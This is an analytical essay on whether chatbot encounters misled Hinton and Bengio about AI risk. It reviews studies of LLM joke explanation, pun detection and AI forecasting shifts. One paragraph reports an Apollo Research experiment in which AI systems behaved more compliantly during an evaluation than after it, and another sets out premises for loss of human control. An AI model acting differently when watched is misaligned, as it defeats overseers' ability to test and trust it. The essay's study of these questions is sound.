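The philosopher Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) describes when you should defer completely to another person's judgement, which means believing what you expect they would believe if they also had any evidence that only you have. That person can be your future self, provided that you trust how that self will respond to the evidence and allow for anything you may have forgotten by then. The nervous passenger fails the first condition. Hinton and Bengio meet it only if someone who has just been astonished by a chatbot judges AI better than someone who has read about it, which the two sides dispute.

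Bengio changed his mind over months, while reading about AI safety, which suggests that he was doing more than reacting to a fright. He was also still worried years later, whereas a shock usually fades. But by then he had warned the public and changed his research, so he had reasons of pride and reputation to keep believing that AI was dangerous, just as he had once had such reasons to believe the opposite.

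People can struggle to believe in a danger even when they have no self-interested reason to doubt it. Carlsmith was paid to think about AI risk and had little to gain from dismissing it, yet the danger seemed unreal to him too. Some of Bengio's calm before 2023 may likewise have come from how hard it is to imagine something that has not happened. An encounter with a chatbot could make the danger easier to imagine, even for someone who had not been deceiving himself.

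### Which risks feel real

If an encounter with a chatbot can make a known danger feel real, dangers that nobody has encountered this way may still feel unreal, however well researchers have documented them. Margaret Mitchell (not the Melanie Mitchell who wrote about Hofstadter), who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, made a related complaint about Hinton the week he left the company. In an Associated Press report carried by ABC News in May 2023, she said she was upset that he had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there, especially after Google forced out Timnit Gebru in 2020. Gebru had studied the harms of large language models before companies sold them widely. Google later forced out Mitchell too.

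Mitchell said that discrimination, hate speech and pornography made of women without their consent were already hurting people. She said Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off."

Her complaint counts against treating Hinton's alarm as a guide to which risks are worst, though it does not show that he was wrong about when machines would overtake people. He could see PaLM's abilities for himself, but the harms on Mitchell's list fell mostly on other people, so he would have had to read or hear about them. Gebru's research was available to him, just as the scaling laws were. If he needed an encounter before a published finding moved him, the risks he warned about depended partly on which encounters he happened to have.

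Hinton had long opposed autonomous weapons and worried about fake news, so he had not ignored present harms altogether. In the same report he said he had been silent about the larger danger because until very recently he had thought it "a long way off", and that he therefore had no real regrets. This explains why he had not warned about extinction earlier, but Mitchell was asking about harms that were already happening.

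The complaint applies less to Bengio. ABC News notes that he had spoken for years about lost jobs, automated weapons and biased data. Even that May, when he largely agreed with Hinton, he said his main concern was people using chatbots to spread disinformation, carry out cyberattacks or destabilise democracies.

Even so, critics have since made a similar complaint about Bengio. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes the writer Reisner, who recalled Bengio warning that future AI systems might deceive their creators and that powerful people might use them to sway public opinion. Reisner objected that Bengio had not mentioned the fake videos already affecting public debate, and had not properly addressed the harm chatbots were doing to some users' mental health. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote on the same theme, titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?"

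## The view that the encounters misled, and what a joke test can show

Hinton and Bengio may have learned something new from the chatbots, or they may only have come to take seriously what others had already published. Both accounts assume that PaLM and ChatGPT could do roughly what the two men thought they saw. Some sceptics doubt this, arguing that fluent language makes a program seem to understand far more than it does, so that even experts overrate it. Others accept that the programs understand but object that this is no evidence of danger. The two objections are separate, and LeCun's position contains some of both.

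### Why fluent language can mislead

A clear explanation from a person is strong evidence that they understand. Someone who can explain why it is funny that a bicycle fell over because it was "two-tired" almost certainly gets the pun, since hardly anyone who missed it could make up a good explanation. A clear explanation from a language model is much weaker evidence, because the model was trained on a great many explanations and can produce something that reads like one even when there is nothing to explain.

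Knowing about this weakness does not protect a person from it. Hofstadter had warned of the Eliza effect for years, yet in 2023 he suggested that chatbots might be thinking. He may have fallen for the effect or noticed real progress.

His former student Melanie Mitchell, who discusses the problem in her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that people credit computers with understanding on very little evidence, so a short chat is a poor test. In 2014, for example, 10 of 30 judges decided after five-minute conversations that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was human. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in a second language, which excused its odd answers. Mitchell's objection is stronger against Hinton, who tried a few jokes, than against Bengio, who spent weeks trying to break ChatGPT.

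The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, describes how a single answer convinced him that language models have "cognitive empathy", the ability to work out what is going on in someone else's mind. He told ChatGPT about a teacher who humiliates a student in front of the class, and asked what a classmate attracted to that student's girlfriend would feel. ChatGPT answered "Schadenfreude" and added that the classmate might hope the girlfriend would reconsider the relationship.

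The answer is good, but jealous rivals are common in stories about school, and Wright does not mention trying a version with the facts changed. He also cites the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who found that GPT-3 correctly answered 40% of classic questions about other people's beliefs and GPT-4 answered 95%. That is better evidence than one conversation, but the classic questions may have been in the models' training data.

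In reply to the idea that the fluency is hollow, Wright points out that a language model starts with no knowledge of words and, by learning to predict text, develops its own way of representing what they mean. If a program needs something like knowledge of meaning to write well, then fluent writing is evidence of that knowledge. The strength of the evidence depends on how well a program can write without such knowledge, which researchers can test.

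### LeCun and the same systems

In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, LeCun told an online audience that it was "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques. Futurism's *It's nothing revolutionary* quotes him as saying that the public saw ChatGPT as revolutionary, when it was really just "well put together". According to Popular Science's *Is ChatGPT groundbreaking?*, he said that Google, "half a dozen startups" and his own company, Meta, had very similar models.

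On 22 January he posted that language models were "still making sh*t up", as Digital Trends reported. He thought this was acceptable in a writing assistant but not in a search engine or a question-answering program. Developers were using people's ratings of answers to train the models further, which in LeCun's opinion reduced the most frequent mistakes "without actually fixing the problem".

Carpenter (2023), in *Meta's A.I. chief says ChatGPT's tech is 'not particularly innovative'*, called LeCun's remark about innovation only half the story. LeCun was talking about a competitor's product, which is a reason to discount his tone. He was less impressed by ChatGPT because it lacked new techniques. Bengio came to agree that it lacked them, but took this as a sign that less remained to be invented.

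They could both be right about the techniques and still disagree about what more scale would do. LeCun also made his remarks two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, which persuaded Bengio that reasoning was improving. His complaint about invented facts was accurate that January, but it was a weaker argument about where the systems were heading because it didn't show how quickly the errors would become rarer.

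Bengio told the Senate that all three Turing Award winners had shortened their timelines, and his testimony is the evidence that LeCun did so. LeCun's own remarks in January were about techniques and errors, not dates. If Bengio described LeCun's view correctly, the year's events led LeCun, too, to expect more capable AI sooner, and he stayed calm because he did not believe that a smarter machine would want to dominate anyone.

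LeCun has since left Meta and started a company. Wright, who calls him the "anti Hinton", wrote in June 2026 that LeCun remained optimistic. By Wright's account, LeCun argues that the people who build these models know them well enough that nothing terrible should take anyone by surprise. That argument does not fit the record well. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately but could predict only some of its abilities. Wright adds that models learned to write code and to reason step by step before engineers set out to refine those skills.

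LeCun could answer that researchers have been surprised by what models can do, which is different from being surprised by what models try to do. A laboratory surprised that its model could write code could still switch the model off. His optimism would then depend on a claim about control, which nobody can check by looking at a model's abilities.

LeCun had the same training as the other two men, access to similar systems and possibly a similar forecast, but he was not alarmed, so the encounters did not have to lead to their conclusion. This doesn't show that they were misled, because his calm is no better evidence than their alarm. It suggests that the three men disagreed mostly about danger.

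### What getting a joke takes

The claim that PaLM understood Hinton's jokes is easier to test than LeCun's optimism, because researchers have a reasonably clear idea of what getting a joke involves. On one standard theory, a joke breaks an expectation, then supplies a reading that makes sense of the oddity. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, apply this theory to a cartoon of a giant amoeba in an aeroplane seat. The man next to it complains, "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." A reader has to notice that an amoeba should not be that big, know that it has one cell and that airlines can expect a very large passenger to pay for a second seat, and see that the man is applying this rule to the amoeba.

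Getting a joke is different from finding it funny. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) separates the facts that make a joke work, which people can agree on, from how amusing it is, which they often dispute. So a program could pass Hinton's test without any sense of humour.

It could also pass without working through the steps above, in at least four ways:

- **Recall.** The joke and its explanation are somewhere in the training text.
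- **Familiar form.** Many English jokes follow a template, such as "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest". A program can learn that sentences of this form are jokes.
- **A stock explanation.** Most puns turn on a word with two meanings, so a program that finds such a word and calls the sentence a play on words will often be right.
- **A hint in the question.** A request to explain a joke already contains the information that there is a joke.

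Testing a program with a newly invented joke, as Hinton reportedly did, rules out only the possibility that it is recalling an existing explanation. His test also lacked a control. He has described asking for explanations of things that were funny, and a program that explains every sentence as a joke would always pass that test. A control would include sentences that look like jokes but are not.

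### The first tests

In *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), Hessel, Marasović and colleagues built three tasks from 14 years of The New Yorker's weekly cartoon caption contest for readers. They later added results for GPT-4 as of May 2023, the month Hinton left Google.

In the matching task, a model had to choose the caption that belonged to a cartoon from a list of five. The other four were finalists from other weeks, so all five were good captions and a model could not pick out the right one by quality. A model given only the captions scored 19%, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 scored 84.5% using people's written descriptions of the cartoons. Three people who looked at the pictures averaged 94%. In the ranking task, a model had to pick the better of two captions for the same cartoon. GPT-4 agreed with the crowd's preference 73% of the time, and the three people agreed with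 it 84% of the time.

The explanation task is closest to what Hinton did. One of the researchers wrote explanations of 651 captions, as if to a friend who did not get the joke. Other people then compared these with explanations written by models, and the people did not know which was which. They preferred the human's explanation to GPT-4's in 68% of pairs. In an earlier round with a version of GPT-3, they preferred the human's in 88%. When GPT-4's explanations were compared directly with GPT-3's, people preferred GPT-4's 93% of the time.

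GPT-4's errors usually came from misreading the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and in the caption one of them says they dislike modern architecture. GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture, but in the joke it is the cave.

PaLM was older than GPT-4 and probably no better at jokes this subtle. So when Hinton spoke out, language models could often explain jokes, but a careful person usually explained them better. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 supports his sense that the ability was improving fast.

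Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, tested ChatGPT between late January and 1 March 2023, the same winter that Bengio was looking for its failures. They asked it about a thousand times for a joke and received 1,008. Over 90% were the same 25 jokes, and four of those made up about half the total. All 25 were already online. ChatGPT then explained 23 of the 25 correctly, including puns that depend on sound, such as "two-tired".

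We can learn little about understanding from those results, since explanations of well-known jokes may be online too. Tests with lines that were not jokes were more informative. ChatGPT had once produced the line "Why did the cookie go to the gym? To get a-cookie-dized." When asked why this was funny, it answered that the last word was a pun on "categorized" and that the cookie was trying to fit into a certain category, without noting that the line made no sense.

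Jentzsch and Kersting also rewrote the 25 jokes to find out what ChatGPT relied on when it classified a sentence:

- When they removed the pun but kept the question-and-answer form and the silly subject, ChatGPT still called roughly half of the results jokes.
- When they kept the pun but turned the joke into a single plain sentence, it recognised only about half.
- When they removed the pun and one of the other features, it called none of them jokes.

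ChatGPT was therefore using both the wordplay and the form of the jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting credit it with not judging by form alone, and they call it a big advance on earlier models. But a person who understood the jokes would have done well on all three sets, because the pun was what made them jokes.

### Spoiling the pun

*Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) describes a harder version of this test. The researchers took 200 puns and wrote four altered versions of each, none of which is a pun. One of the originals was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on". They replaced "dragon" with a word of similar meaning ("wyvern"), a synonym of "drag on" ("prolong"), a nonsense phrase with a similar sound ("brag gone") and an unrelated word ("tick"). They then asked seven language models whether each sentence contained a pun.

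GPT-4o, which did best overall, was right about only 33% of the sentences with a similar-sounding phrase. Its best result on any of the four kinds was 59%. Random guessing would have been right half the time. All seven models did much better on ordinary sentences without puns, with accuracy of around 80% or higher.

How well GPT-4o does on this test depends heavily on the control. I will assume, in its favour, that it recognises every real pun. It wrongly accepts at most about 20% of ordinary sentences, so a "yes" is at least about five times (1 / 0.2) as likely for a real pun as for an ordinary sentence. But it accepts 67% of the sentences spoiled with a similar-sounding phrase, so a "yes" is only about 1.5 times (1 / 0.67) as likely for a real pun as for a spoiled one. Its "yes" therefore helps to distinguish puns from ordinary sentences but is poor evidence that a pun works.

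Zangari and Marcuzzo also tested familiar joke templates. In one standard collection of puns, 171 of the 173 test sentences that used common templates were puns, so a program that relied on the template would almost always be right. They put together 600 puns and 600 ordinary sentences that shared six of these templates. For instance, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but it becomes an ordinary sentence when "chaotic" replaces "a joke". About 98% of the sentences that GPT-4o called puns in the standard collection were puns, compared with 80% in the new set.

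Five native English speakers examined 80 wrong answers from each of three leading models. The most common mistake was claiming a second meaning that the rest of the sentence did not support. The next was pairing two words that do not sound enough alike for a pun. Models process text as chunks of letters, without sound, which may explain some of the sound errors. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models also reconstruct the original pun from a spoiled one, or are swayed by a question that implies there is a pun.

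If the models do repair puns, the result is less damning than it looks. To get from "brag gone" back to "drag on", a model has to work out or remember the joke the writer had in mind, as people do when they hear a joke told badly. Zangari and Marcuzzo acknowledge that the models may have been trained on many of the original puns, so it is hard to tell whether they worked out the jokes or remembered them. The models performed reasonably on 128 puns that the researchers collected or wrote to avoid this problem. GPT-4o scored 87% at telling those puns from rewritten versions without wordplay, on a measure that penalizes both missed puns and false alarms.

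Hinton could have applied this test in a minute by changing the key word in his joke after PaLM explained it, then asking again. If PaLM had explained the ruined version just as confidently, he would have had reason to be less shocked.

### How later models do

Zangari and Marcuzzo tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and companies have released several generations since. The results show a flaw in those models, but not whether it persists in newer ones.

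Narad and colleagues tested whether models could explain the jokes in about 300 captioned cartoons. For each cartoon, they listed one to three facts that any correct explanation has to include. For a cartoon of a weasel politician saying "As a weasel, I need your vote", the explanation must mention that people insult politicians by calling them weasels. A model read a description of the cartoon and explained the joke in its own words, and GPT-4o checked whether the explanation contained each fact. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, included 87.5% of the facts. Other leading models of the time included around 80%.

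These scores are somewhat too high, because the automatic marker passed about 15% of the answers that human experts failed. On the 100 facts that models missed most often, o3 scored 60% and GPT-4o 43%. In one joke, an elf complains that a message from Santa went "way, way beyond jolly," and no model explained that this casts Santa as a boss making advances to an employee.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training an existing model to reason, using only mathematical and scientific problems. In the study, R1-Zero explained jokes clearly better than the model it started from. Scores on the joke test also rose and fell with scores on tests of scientific knowledge and abstract puzzles, though the comparison covered only a few models. If explaining jokes were mostly recall, practice at mathematics should not help much. These results are some of the best evidence that Hinton was right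 to treat explaining jokes as a sign of general understanding.

Vural and colleagues repeated Hessel's matching task in 2026 with models that could look at the cartoons. o3 chose the right caption 83% of the time. An expert caption writer got every one right, while 21 ordinary participants averaged 53%. Hessel and colleagues had reported 94% for people, but two of the three people in that study were its authors, who knew this kind of humour well. Whether o3 is better or worse than humans at matching therefore depends on which humans it is compared with. Vural and colleagues warn that o3 may have had an advantage because OpenAI has a partnership with the magazine's publisher, though they have no evidence that o3 was trained on the contest.

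Judging which joke is funnier is a separate skill, and models have done well at it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo picked the funnier of two captions about 70% of the time. The benchmark's developers therefore made the task harder by pairing top-ten captions with ones ranked around 1,000th. On that harder comparison, Vural and colleagues found that o3 agreed with the crowd 69% of the time, while their expert agreed with it only 60% of the time. The expert may have had different taste from the public.

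Models have been less impressive at writing jokes. *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) describes a "lazy" pattern in which they repeat the same pun words, much as ChatGPT kept returning to its 25 jokes. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) compared jokes written by nine models and found that quality correlated with skill at comic techniques, such as escalation and brevity, rather than with size alone. Smaller models trained specially for comedy did as well as far larger ones. *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) adds that tests of joke writing are still scarcer and less mature than tests of recognition or explanation.

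Together, the studies support a moderate version of the claim that Hinton was misled. One good explanation did not show that PaLM understood jokes reliably, and models released three years later still explained nonexistent puns. But the ability to explain jokes was real, improved quickly, and was connected to reasoning in general. Someone who dismissed the joke explanation in 2022 as a trick of fluent language would have predicted the next three years less accurately than Hinton did.

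### From understanding to danger

Suppose that PaLM had understood every joke perfectly. It would still take several more premises to conclude that AI is dangerous:

- **Greater ability.** Later systems will go beyond what people can do, and in practical matters such as planning and persuasion as well as in talk.
- **Goals.** Those systems will pursue aims over time, and some of the aims will conflict with what people want.
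- **Loss of control.** People will be unable to correct such a system or switch it off.
- **Speed.** All this will happen before researchers and governments have worked out how to prevent it.

A conversation cannot establish any of these. If a chatbot writes that it has no wish to harm anyone, or that it longs to escape, either sentence is more text of the kind it learned to produce. In a conversation it only replies to messages, so finding out what it does with a goal requires giving it a task, tools and time. Whether people could stop it depends on computer security, laws and how much they rely on it, none of which a conversation shows. Measuring the speed of progress requires comparing successive systems.

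Wright's own argument shows the gap. He reasons that if AI systems learn to read people better than people can read them, LeCun's reassurance about human understanding is reversed. He then says that this could matter hugely if AI systems end up competing with people for influence. The danger depends on that second condition, and his chat about the humiliated student gave no evidence that it will be met.

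He turns to an experiment for evidence about goals. In 2024, by his account, Apollo Research let AI systems find a fake memo saying that they would not be deployed if they failed an evaluation, along with evidence that their evaluators wanted behaviour that conflicted with the systems' instructions. Several systems went along with the evaluators more during the test than after it. The researchers contrived the situation, so the experiment shows what the systems could do in it, but not how often they would do it elsewhere. Still, joking with a chatbot could not provide this kind of evidence.

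Conversation does provide direct evidence about some smaller dangers. It can show how persuasive a chatbot is. A competent answer to a harmful request is also evidence of the risk of misuse, which was Bengio's first worry, but neither shows that people might lose control of AI.

The pioneers' defenders can reasonably reply that someone who accepts all but one premise of an argument needs evidence only on that one. Bengio already accepted Russell's case about control and doubted only the timing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 removed that doubt, so his conclusion had to change, even though neither system had shown him anything about control.

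The same reply explains LeCun's calm. In the worked example at the start, Ruth thought that human-level AI would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the joke raised her estimate of the overall risk from 2% to about 7%. Someone who made the same inference from the joke but put that chance at one in 10,000 would go from 0.002% to about 0.007%. Only Ruth would have reason to sign open letters, and arguing about jokes would not bring the two closer to agreement.

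The reply fits Hinton less well. By his own account he had always more or less ignored the existential threat, so he could not have been filling in the one missing premise of an argument he already accepted. He had to take up the other premises at about the same time, which he did by reasoning about copying, subgoals and competition. The joke at most prompted him to think about danger.

Hofstadter's worry required the fewest extra assumptions. He feared in large part that machines would make human minds look trivial, which could happen even if they had no goals and people could switch them off at any time. If a program really could find the essence of a situation, as he told Brooks, the conversation itself was evidence for what he feared.

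The reply also has a weakness when applied to Bengio. He accepted Russell's argument when he thought nothing would follow from it for decades, and people seldom examine an argument closely when nothing depends on it. If he agreed too easily in 2019, using chatbots could not have corrected that mistake, but his reading on AI safety in 2023 could have. He looked in that reading, not in his tests of ChatGPT, for a reason to think such machines could be controlled, and he did not find one.

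## Did people who already followed the data change their forecasts?

One way to check what the chatbots taught Hinton and Bengio is to look at people who already followed published results and had recorded when they expected human-level AI. If using a chatbot gives information beyond those results, these people should have shortened their forecasts when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If it mainly makes known facts vivid, they should have shortened them sooner, when researchers published the results.

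If people who already followed the data left their forecasts unchanged after ChatGPT, that would be evidence against the view that chatbots gave new information. A changed forecast would not prove that view, since Carlsmith knew the trends and was shaken anyway. ChatGPT is also a better test than GPT-4 because OpenAI released it with hardly any test scores. OpenAI published many scores with GPT-4, so a forecaster could learn a good deal about that system without using it.

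### The surprise of 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. He asked people to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022, and by the same date in the next three years. Each benchmark carried a $5,000 prize pool. The results for the first year were:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Actual best score |
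|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU: multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2: recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10: recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The scores on MATH and MMLU both fell outside the range that the forecasters had thought 90% likely. When they made their predictions, the best MATH score was 6.9%, and they did not expect it to pass 50% until 2025. Steinhardt, whose group had created the test, thought even that forecast was fast. Google's Minerva model passed 50% on the day the first forecasts came due.

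The forecasters may not have tried very hard, as the average participant stood to win about $80 per benchmark. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty they could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. They worked without those limits, and the 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

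People paid to watch the scores were also surprised by a published number, several months before ChatGPT. One reader wrote that Steinhardt's results, a set of percentages, had made him feel gloomier about AI than any other post on the forum that year. Forecasters had not always underestimated progress, though. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a 2021 review of 64 AI questions that found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had been expecting too much progress.

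On 17 July 2022, Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for the scores of June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with the results. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than a lower one. The best MMLU score was at the 66th percentile. GPT-4 achieved the best MMLU score, and a specially trained version of it achieved the best MATH score. Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, did slightly better than Steinhardt, while Hypermind's forecasters again predicted far too low a score on MMLU.

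This is good evidence that GPT-4's measured abilities did not greatly surprise people who knew the mid-2022 results. But it covers only two benchmarks, neither of which resembles a conversation, and people who correctly predict an exam score can still be startled by what a system with that score can do.

### What forecasters on Metaculus did

Metaculus has two long-running questions about general AI, and their forecast histories show when users changed their minds. The easier question is when a single system will pass a set of tests that a typical college graduate could pass, including a mathematics exam and a video game. The harder question also requires robotic skills and passing a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try their best to identify the machine.

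The forecast date for the easier question had hovered around the 2040s for about a year before it began to move earlier in April 2022. By 12 April it had moved six years, to 2036, according to Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) put it at 2033 by 18 April and linked the change to three recent pieces of work: the image generator DALL-E 2, the language model PaLM, and the Chinchilla paper on getting better models from the same computing power. In June, New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) gave the date as January 2029.

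Forecasts on the harder question shifted just as sharply. Our World in Data's *AI timelines* (2023) gives the forecasters' median as 2058 in March 2022 and 2040 in both July and November.

On 31 October the forecast date for the easier question was 2028. On 9 December, nine days after ChatGPT's release, the New Savanna blogger found it at 30 October 2027. He wondered whether ChatGPT had moved the date and concluded that if so, it was "not by much". But these forecasters may have been as slow to react as Bengio, who needed a month or two to revise his opinion.

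Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that by 24 March 2023, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, Metaculus forecasts put weak AGI a little over two years away and AGI about ten years away. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, also written after GPT-4's release, gives January 2026 for weak AGI and October 2031 for AGI.

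Forecasters who had already responded to the published results changed their forecasts again after ChatGPT and GPT-4, by about the same proportion as before. The expected wait for the harder date fell from 36 years to 18 between March and July 2022, and from 18 to about 8.5 between November 2022 and the spring of 2023. Counted in years, most of the change came before ChatGPT, since the date moved 18 years in the first period and about 9 in the second. But a date 18 years away cannot come 18 years closer again, so proportions are a fairer comparison.

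Part of both falls may have come from new forecasters joining rather than existing ones changing their minds. The number of forecasters on the easier question went from 284 to 354 in the month before Leong's 2022 post, and The Decoder later counted 747. If the newcomers were more worried than the regulars, the median would drop without anyone revising a forecast.

The drop that spring may not have been a response to data alone, either. Astral Codex Ten points out that many Metaculus forecasters read the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky announced in early April that he had become extremely pessimistic about AI. His post contained little new about dates, but its emotional tone affected readers much more than his earlier warnings had. An essay, like a chatbot, can make a known argument vivid, and people who read the same essays can talk each other into alarm.

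A reader of Leong's 2023 post defended those who had waited. Before the public could use these systems, he wrote, AI news had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and people could only tell by using them that GPT-4 worked and IBM's much-advertised Watson did not. This fairly describes people who rely on the news. It fits Steinhardt's forecasters less well, because a score on a difficult test can also show whether a system works. It fits Hinton least of all, since he worked at Google.

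### The same people before and after

Samotsvety's forecasts avoid the problem of changing membership because nearly the same people made them before and after ChatGPT's release. In the autumn of 2022 they estimated a 32% chance of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) within 20 years. When they met again on 21 January 2023, eight of them gave an average of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050 (Samotsvety, 2023). A straight line between those two figures gives about 50% by late 2042, the end of the 20-year period in the earlier forecast.

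Going from 32% to 50% roughly doubles the odds, which is a likelihood ratio of two, compared with ten for the joke that persuaded Ruth. The group said it changed its forecast because it had spent more time thinking about the question and had begun to picture progress year by year, instead of relying on general rules about how often big inventions happen. It also cited "significant time interacting with state of the art systems", other people's new applications, and news that Microsoft might invest billions more in OpenAI.

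This is the only record here in which people who followed AI closely gave their own use of the systems as a reason for changing their forecasts. It was one of several reasons, so it must have less than doubled the odds, unless some of the others lowered them.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the growth of computing power to forecast a median date of 2050 for AI that would transform the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She moved that date up to 2040 in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. She is the clearest example of how someone who follows trend data would change their forecast if the second reading is right.

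A much larger group hardly changed its forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. They stopped revising their answers on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the median date for advanced AI as 2060 among the superforecasters and 2046 among the experts. On 31 October, Metaculus forecasters gave 2028 for a less demanding definition and 2040 for a more demanding one. People with access to the same published results could evidently differ by 20 years or more.

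Some of them changed their forecasts during the tournament after a score was published. Their first forecasts gave only a 5% chance that the best score on the MATH benchmark in 2024 would be above 55%, and then Minerva reached 50% with two years to go. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

Chatbots seem to have had less effect. The Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, and they mostly did not want to change their minds, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. In April and May, weeks after GPT-4's release, the institute also brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups disagreed strongly about the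 chance of an existential catastrophe.

These questions were mostly about danger, on which a chatbot's abilities have little bearing, so it is not very surprising that people kept their views. The superforecasters were also probably not following AI closely. Peter McCluskey, one of them, recalled that many suspected the recent progress was another round of hype, and that he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. They resembled neither Ruth nor Omar, since they had heard about the results but did not believe they meant much.

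### AI researchers changed their minds later

Hinton and Bengio were researchers, not professional forecasters, and their colleagues' forecasts had been surveyed before. The project AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016, their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, 2022) reports on a survey conducted mostly in autumn 2019, which used a looser definition and got an average answer of 2060.

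AI Impacts asked again between 12 June and 3 August 2022, when the PaLM paper was already public and Metaculus forecasters had halved their expected wait. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the new forecast as 2059, and *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) gives it as a wait of 37 years. That wait was about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six years had passed since then, so the forecast date had moved only about two years earlier.

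In the autumn of 2023 the project surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences and journals. Their aggregate date was 2047. The date had moved 12 years earlier in little more than a year, after moving two years earlier in the previous six years. If the results published in 2020–22 had been enough to persuade researchers, most of this shift should have appeared in the summer of 2022.

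Most researchers therefore changed their minds at about the same time as Hinton and Bengio. They may have done so for the same reasons, or partly because Hinton and Bengio had. By that autumn they had read about Hinton's resignation, the open letter and the extinction statement, and the opinions of the field's most famous members probably had some effect on them.

The figures are also rough. Only 738 of the 4,271 people AI Impacts contacted in 2022 replied, and 356 of them completed the question about human-level AI. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were asked about a logically similar idea, the full automation of all occupations, gave an average date of 2138. That was 77 years later than the date for human-level AI, so a change of 12 years is small by comparison. But the project used the same definition of high-level machine intelligence both times, so the change is more reliable than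 either date.

### How the moves compare

The table shows each forecast as the number of years the forecaster expected to wait. Hinton and Bengio gave ranges, so the comparison uses the midpoint of each.

| | Wait before | Wait after | Shorter by a factor of | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hinton** | 30–50 years | 5–20 years | about 3 | by spring 2023 |
| **Bengio** | 20–100 years | 5–20 years | about 5 | winter and spring 2022–23 |
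| **Metaculus, harder question** | 36 years | 8.5 years | about 4 | half in spring 2022, half after November |
| **AI Impacts surveys** | 37 years | 24 years | about 1.5 | between summer 2022 and autumn 2023 |
| **Cotra** | 30 years | 18 years | under 2 | between 2020 and 2022 |

Hinton and Bengio changed their forecasts about as much as the Metaculus forecasters did and reached a similar view, with the forecasters' date of October 2031 falling within the two men's range. If a clever program led Hinton and Bengio to overreact, several hundred hobby forecasters overreacted by the same amount. But the forecasters had made half of their change before ChatGPT came out, using information that Hinton and Bengio could also have used.

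The cause of the half that came afterwards is harder to identify. GPT-4's release gave forecasters new test scores and a new system to try within the same few days, and Metaculus does not record which of its users tried it. AI Impacts' 2023 respondents had had access to ChatGPT for most of a year, but the date they gave does not depend on how often, if ever, they had used it. The limited evidence suggests that test scores mattered more to the forecasters than trying the systems, because the forecast date for the easier milestone hardly moved in the days after ChatGPT's release and moved further after GPT-4's.

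Something similar happened later, when people were predicting benchmark scores for the end of 2025. While they were doing so, OpenAI announced strong results for o3, a model the public could not yet use. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, people who submitted forecasts after the announcement generally expected faster progress, having learned only from reported numbers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the group did well overall. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best score was 40.7%. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

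### Nobody can score the 5 to 20 years yet

Hinton and Bengio gave a range of 2028 to 2043 for the arrival of human-level AI, and that period has not begun. They will have been wrong if it arrives before 2028 or has not arrived by the end of 2043. Even a correct forecast would be weak evidence of skill, because the range is 15 years wide and each man made the forecast once.

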